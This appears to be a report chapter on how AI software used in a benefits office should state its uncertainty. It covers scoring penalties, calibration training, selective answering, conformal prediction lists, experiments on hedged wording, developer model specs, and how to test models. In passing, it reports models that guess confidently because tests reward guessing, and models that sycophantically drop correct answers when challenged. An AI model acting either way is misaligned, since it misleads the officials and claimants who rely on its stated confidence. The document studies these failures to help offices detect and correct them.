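Most tests of language models reward guessing over expressing doubt, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Companies use such scores to select and improve their models, so they tend to end up with models that guess when unsure.

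Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is three points, so a model that is 75% likely to be right expects 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 and gains nothing by answering. At 60% it expects to lose 0.6 points. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty as two, a slip that its own formula exposes.)

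An office could write the same rule into its contract with a supplier. In the earlier example, the software should refuse a claim only if the refusal is more than 95% likely to be right, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points. For awards, where the threshold was 50%, the penalty would be one point. If the contract instead paid for each correct decision and deducted nothing for mistakes, the supplier would have an incentive to sell software that never passed a claim to an official.

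Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not guarantee that it will abstain often enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The questions were about obscure facts, such as when a 19th-century Mexican politician was vice president. A model that is given a claimant's file should have an easier task, but this result is a good reason to test it.

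### Training a model to give honest confidence

Changing the reward during training attacks the problem more directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence with each answer and subtracted the squared error that the Brier score uses. The reward is:

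1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong, minus (confidence − result)²

Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 points when right and loses 0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.27. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and loses 0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. The accurate figure therefore gives the higher average score.

A model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. An answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with that confidence, scores *p*² on average. A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%, but it would score zero.

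The researchers tried this on a fairly small model, with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack evidence it needed, much like an office with an incomplete file. Ordinary training left a calibration error of 37 points, and the new reward reduced it to three. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

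*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used further training to restore calibration in models that companies had already trained on human preferences. This cut one model's calibration error from about 20 points to two. Training for low calibration error alone reduced the error almost to zero, but the model was drifting towards random guessing and only 25% of its answers were right. A supplier that advertises excellent calibration should therefore also have to show how often its model is right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

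### Answering only when confident

Selective answering means letting a model answer only when its confidence is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both its mistakes and its coverage, the share of questions it answers. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that confident falsehoods are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues agree that models can abstain, but think that doing so withholds too many good answers.

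In their simulation, a well-calibrated model is wrong on 25% of questions and its confidence has an area under the curve of 0.71. To cut its mistakes to 5%, it must withhold 52% of its right answers. With an area of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them. The loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95, but the methods they reviewed mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

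If the 5% is counted out of all claims, the simulated model would decide 360 of every 1,000 claims correctly and 50 wrongly, and pass the other 590 to officials. About one in eight of the automatic decisions would still be wrong. A chatbot user gets no answer when the model withholds one, but an official can still decide a withheld claim, so withholding mainly takes up staff time. With 590 claims left for officials, the software would not halve an office's caseload, even if the office had bought it for that purpose.

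Tests on actual models show a somewhat better trade. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the model abstained. The published scores imply these approximate results for two of the models:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5 with the check | 42% | 14% | 44% |
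| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with the check | 61% | 9% | 30% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the mistakes and about one-seventh of the right answers. A quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, because a model can make the same mistake twice. The check would also lower the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, which gives companies little reason to adopt it.

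### When the claimants or the rules change

Calibration describes a program's record on a particular set of cases. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of three points on the kind of question it was trained on, but 21 points on average across six unfamiliar sets of questions. That was still far better than the 46 points after ordinary training. In a benefit office, though, an error of 21 points could mean that a program refuses people with a stated confidence of 95% but is right only 74% of the time.

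A change in who applies can have the same effect even if the form and the rules stay the same. Suppose a program gives 1,000 claimants a 4% chance of being entitled, and 40 of them are. The office refuses them all automatically because they fall below its 5% threshold. Then an advice charity starts encouraging people with strong cases to apply, and 80 of the next 1,000 claimants with similar records are entitled. The program still gives them a 4% chance, so the office refuses them all, although their true chance is now 8% and an official should look at every claim. The program may still rank claimants as well as before, so a report that gave only the area under the curve might not reveal the problem.

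A new policy can also change how often the outcome that a score predicts occurs. If a court began sending text-message reminders, defendants with a stated 30% risk of missing court might miss it only 20% of the time. Judges who still saw 30% would set bail for some people who needed only a reminder.

A change in the legal test can be worse, because a program trained on old claims will keep applying the old rule, which can make its ranking less accurate as well as its calibration. A language model could read the new rule in its instructions and might apply it correctly, but all the office's evidence about when to trust the model's confidence would come from claims decided under the old rule.

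The office should therefore repeat its random checks after any such change, but a small sample will reveal only large errors in the software's stated confidence. In 200 claims on which the software was 95% confident, officials should find about ten mistakes if that confidence is justified, though chance alone could easily produce anything from four to 16. Thirty mistakes would clearly suggest that its true accuracy was nearer 85%, but 14 would not show whether it was 95% or 93%. The office should also sample rare conditions separately, because 200 claims picked at random might include only one or two such cases.

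## How a model should state its uncertainty

Accurate confidence figures from software don't help an office if its caseworkers ignore or misread them. A good statement of uncertainty leads caseworkers to follow the software more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Researchers have tested several forms with people, including percentages, lists of possible outcomes, warnings in words, and giving no recommendation.

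### Percentages

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, is one of the best-known early tests of whether showing people a model's confidence helps them decide when to trust it. Participants used census data and a model's prediction to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high than when it was low, as they should, but their guesses were no more accurate overall. They had little information that the model lacked, so when they doubted its answer, they had no better one.

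A caseworker has the full file and a telephone, but she cannot tell from "refusal, 85%" which page to open or whom to call. She may also misunderstand the number. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people often misinterpret numerical and visual statements of uncertainty, and that even experts do so. She could take 85% to mean that the claimant clearly fails the test, when it means that about 15 in 100 such refusals are wrong. Stating the correct meaning on the screen would at least remove that ambiguity.

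### Lists of possible outcomes

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's probabilities into a list of outcomes, with a guarantee of how often the list will include the right one. Suppose a claim can end in a refusal, a standard award or a higher award, and the office wants the list to include the right outcome at least 90% of the time. The most common version works like this:

1. The office takes 99 past claims with known right outcomes, none of which the software saw in training.
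2. The software gives each possible outcome of each claim a probability. The claim's error score is 1 minus the probability of the right outcome, so if the software gave the right outcome 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. The office sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. With *n* past claims and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
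4. For each new claim, the software lists every outcome whose error score would be 0.85 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 15%.

| New claim | Refusal | Standard award | Higher award | What the screen lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 2% | Refusal |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% | Refusal, standard award |
| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The guarantee holds if the new claim comes from the same population as the old ones. Its error score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, so the score has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The guarantee holds even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities produce longer lists.

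The guarantee holds only on average across all claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the list could include the right outcome for 874 of 950 claimants with common conditions (92%) but only 26 of 50 with rare ones (52%), and the total would still be 900 (90%). The guarantee can fail when the claimants or the rules change. If an office has only two outcomes, award and refusal, a caseworker who sees both on the list learns only that the software has not ruled out either one.

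*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that included the right answer equally often. One likely reason is that the length of a conformal list shows how hard the item is. Dongping Zhang and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results when people labelled images. Conformal lists did no better than the model's top guesses on easy images, and sometimes did worse, but they helped with images unlike those the model had learned from.

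In an image-labelling experiment with 2,751 participants, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found that people did better when they had to choose from the model's list of possible answers than when they could also choose an answer outside it. But the participants had no outside information about the images. A caseworker who has watched a claimant struggle to walk has such information, and requiring caseworkers to choose from the list would block some of the overrides most likely to help.

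The best use of a list is also not well defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. For claim B, the caseworker needs to weigh how likely a refusal is to be wrong against the harm a wrong refusal would do, but the list alone does not show that likelihood. The office could solve this by showing the probabilities beside the list, provided it has checked them.

### Hedges in words

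A language model can also express doubt in words. Kim and colleagues had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. One group saw no hedges, another saw a first-person hedge on half the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the third saw an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

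People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% of those who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, but their improvement over those who saw no hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising given how often the AI was wrong.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Their exploratory breakdown shows what the hedges did:

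| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

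Some of the benefit of first-person hedges seems to have come from making people warier of the system in general. People who saw these hedges did better than the no-hedge group even on wrong answers that had no hedge, and they were also less willing to use the system in future. But the hedges also prompted people to check. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

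In the same figures, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore helps only with answers that are wrong more than about 26% of the time (3.0 divided by 11.4). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates are imprecise, and people might react differently to a better system. But if they reacted the same way to software that was right 95% of the time, adding a first-person hedge to every recommendation would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points.

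### What readers take from a fluent answer

Kim and colleagues had to write the hedges themselves. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models from 2023 rarely hedged unless asked. Only 5% of their answers to plain questions included any expression of confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for one, most of the nine models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Of the answers that sounded certain, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those that sounded doubtful, so the wording gave some indication of whether an answer was correct.

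One cause seems to be training on human preferences. A reward model, which scores answers during training, gave plain statements an average of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Readers also treat an answer with no stated confidence as a confident one. In a trivia game about capital cities, people relied about 90% of the time on answers that opened with an expression of certainty, and almost as often on plain statements. A caseworker will therefore probably treat a recommendation without a warning as a confident one.

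In a longer version of the game, people received feedback over 50 rounds. When the hedges always matched the AI's mistakes, people learned to use them almost perfectly and made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made the right choice only 86% of the time in the remaining rounds, although the hedges were reliable by then. A group that had seen five needless hedges recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that an office should worry more about false confidence in the first weeks of a new system than about excessive caution.

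Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well a model's answers and explanations convey its confidence to readers. They calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, then showed people the model's answer and explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance.

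Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A supplier that adds a page of reasoning to every recommendation may therefore lead people to trust its wrong recommendations more.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence, "I am somewhat sure" for medium and "I am sure" for high. They did this by selecting the responses people had given when the wording happened to match. The matched wording brought readers' estimates closer to the models' real accuracy and made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers did not improve, for much the same reason as in the 2020 study of incomes. When readers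 replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

These experiments recruited members of the public online and used models that are now old, so an office would still need to test its own staff with a current model.

A newer experiment suggests more detailed warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on single tokens, on the relations an answer asserts, and on the whole answer. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more but no better at detecting its errors. Marks on relations led people to open fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

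### Withholding the recommendation

Software can also hide its recommendation when its confidence is low. The office loses the hidden recommendations that were correct, but a doubtful one does not influence the caseworker before she has read the file.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues had people judge wildlife photographs that an AI had declined to decide on. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had declined but did not see what it would have predicted. This suggests that the screen should display "The software has not made a recommendation because its confidence is low" and leave out the probable outcome.

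Kim and colleagues' figures also support withholding very doubtful answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer with a first-person hedge were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When the AI was right, people who saw the hedged answer did better, at 89.2% compared with 77.9%. On these numbers, withholding an answer is better than hedging it only if the answer is wrong more than about 47% of the time. The threshold would be lower when the decision is a refusal, because mistaken refusals do more harm.

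When the software makes no recommendation, it can still show the caseworker the relevant evidence. But the office must allow enough time to assess the claim, since a caseworker with four and a half minutes may guess.

### What developers ask of their models

When an office builds on a commercial model, the developer has already shaped some of the model's behaviour. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document describing the behaviour it wants, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, and not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. When information is missing, the model should usually try to find it in files or other trusted sources before asking the user. In the claim office, that would mean searching for the physiotherapist's report before asking the caseworker about it.

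These honesty rules are defaults that an explicit instruction can override. A contractor could tell the model to give a firm recommendation on every claim, and the caseworker might never know. So the office should ask its supplier for the instructions the model is given.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, ranked a hedged wrong answer below no answer, and a confident wrong answer below both. OpenAI has revised it several times since, and an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

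In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask that Anthropic's Claude models convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. They also count it as a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and does not fully fit some of its specialised ones, so an office that buys a specialised model should ask which rules apply.

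Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and that some behaviours, such as expressing calibrated uncertainty, may need their own training techniques. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and used another model to grade the responses. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. An earlier audit of 16 models from six companies, *SpecEval* (2025), scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 84% on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 at 79% on OpenAI's rules.

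These totals cover everything from tone to dangerous requests, so they are a poor measure of how well a model states its uncertainty. The OpenAI test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, fewer than three per rule, and uses simple everyday conversations. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers report results for each behaviour, and mentions that OpenAI already treats "Express uncertainty" separately. A result for that behaviour would help an office choose a model, but it would not show how caseworkers respond to the model's warnings. Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends testing hedges with a system's actual users because measures against overreliance can backfire.

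### One assessment written three ways

Suppose the warehouse worker's file contains one measurement of her walking, a hospital note from March that records 80 metres but does not mention pain. She saw a physiotherapist in May, and that report has not arrived. The software could write this assessment with false confidence:

> The claimant does not meet the walking test. Medical evidence establishes that she can walk 80 metres. Recommendation: refuse.

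It could also hedge everything:

> Based on the available information, the claimant may not meet the walking test. Individual circumstances vary and this assessment may contain errors. An official should consider all the evidence carefully. Recommendation: refuse.

Or it could name the doubtful fact, explain how that fact affects the outcome, and propose a check:

> I'm not sure that this claimant fails the walking test. The only measurement is 80 metres, from a March hospital note that does not mention pain. The physiotherapist's report from May is missing. If she has severe pain before 50 metres, she qualifies. I suggest phoning the clinic or the claimant before deciding. About 30 in 100 refusals on files like this one have proved wrong.

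The first version treats a measurement as a conclusion, although the note doesn't show that she can walk 50 metres without severe pain. The second is accurate but would fit any claim. Only the third gives the caseworker something to do that could change the result.

The office can estimate the value of the check from the same losses as before: 10 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a wrongful award and 0.5 for a full review. With a 30% chance that she is entitled, the expected loss is 3.0 for refusing, 0.7 for awarding immediately and 0.5 for a full review. If the 0.2 for an official's time represents 36 minutes, a five-minute call adds about 0.03. Suppose the call settles the matter reliably in eight cases out of ten and the other two go to full review. The expected loss is then 0.03 for the call plus 0.2 × 0.5 for the full reviews, or 0.13, about a quarter of the 0.5 for reviewing every such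 file in full.

The experiments support some features of the third version better than others.

| Feature | Support |
|---|---|
| First-person doubt | Kim and colleagues found that it improved accuracy, with an AI that was wrong half the time |
| Short text | Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length raised confidence but not discernment |
| Doubt only where errors are more likely | People used such hedges well in the game by Zhou and colleagues, and the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues agrees |
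| Naming the doubtful fact | Reasoning only, and the results of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* are a warning |
| Stating its effect on the outcome | Reasoning only |
| Proposing a check | Mostly reasoning, though hedges did prompt some people to search for themselves |

The main risk in naming one fact is that the caseworker will check only that fact. The clinic may confirm that the claimant can walk 80 metres comfortably, while a second mistake, such as a misread date of birth, goes unnoticed. An office could test this by trying the three versions on old claims, including some with a second error that the software has not flagged.

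### Warnings that officials ignore or misread

People who see a warning on every claim may stop reading the warnings. Kim and colleagues' participants answered only eight questions each, so the experiment could not show what happens after months of use. A review of hospital studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about unsafe prescriptions. Many of those warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable.

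Rarer warnings are more useful if they appear on the refusals most likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong. If the software warns about all 1,000, only 5% of the warnings are on mistaken refusals. If it instead warns about 100 refusals that include 30 of the mistakes, that share rises to 30%, and only about 2% of the other refusals are wrong. The caseworker has a good reason to stop when she sees a warning. But she will also be reassured when she doesn't see one, so the office still needs to check a sample of the other 900.

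Officials may also read the same words differently. In Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, 52% of readers relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and the rest preferred to look it up. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied how people in 24 countries understood phrases such as "very likely" in reports by the UN's climate panel. Readers tended to interpret the phrases less extremely than the panel intended, but came closer to its meaning when a numerical range appeared beside the words. An office could likewise use a few fixed phrases and show the tested error rate beside each one. Caseworkers would then have the same information, though they would not all be equally cautious.

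### Shifting blame and giving way

Suppliers have a reason to prefer blanket hedging, because it lets them blame any mistake on the official who ignored the warning. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the search engine hedged to avoid liability. In the claim office, the second version of the assessment would leave a record that the caseworker was told to consider all the evidence, though nobody had given her time to do so.

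The office can discourage this tactic by requiring the supplier to report error rates separately for recommendations with and without a warning. If both rates are 5%, the warnings don't identify which recommendations are more likely to be wrong, and the contract should not treat them as a safeguard. The office should also decide who carries out each proposed check. If the software can request the missing report, it should do so before passing the task to a caseworker. If a check requires a person, managers have to count it as part of the caseworker's workload.

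A model's stated confidence is also worthless if the model abandons an answer whenever someone objects. Developers call this sycophancy. OpenAI wants its models to keep the same factual position however the user phrases the question, and not to change it merely to agree. Early models were bad at this. When Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) challenged several models' answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

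Suppose 90 of 100 recommended refusals are right, and a caseworker challenges each one without giving any new facts.

| | Right refusals withdrawn (of 90) | Wrong refusals withdrawn (of 10) | Share of withdrawn refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that yields to almost anyone | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Model that reconsiders the evidence | 9 | 6 | 40% |

The caseworker learns nothing when the first model changes its answer, because 10% of refusals in general were wrong anyway. An official can also get whichever answer she prefers from that model, then record that the software gave the same answer as she did. When the second model changes its answer, the caseworker has a good reason to open the file.

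A model that never changed its answer would be no better, since the caseworker may have information that the model lacks. If she types that the claimant has to stop in severe pain after 30 metres, the recommendation should change. An office can test for both faults on old claims by objecting to some recommendations without giving a reason and challenging others with a relevant new document. A useful model will usually keep its recommendation in the first case and revise it in the second. The office should log both kinds of challenge so that a later reviewer can see what changed the answer.
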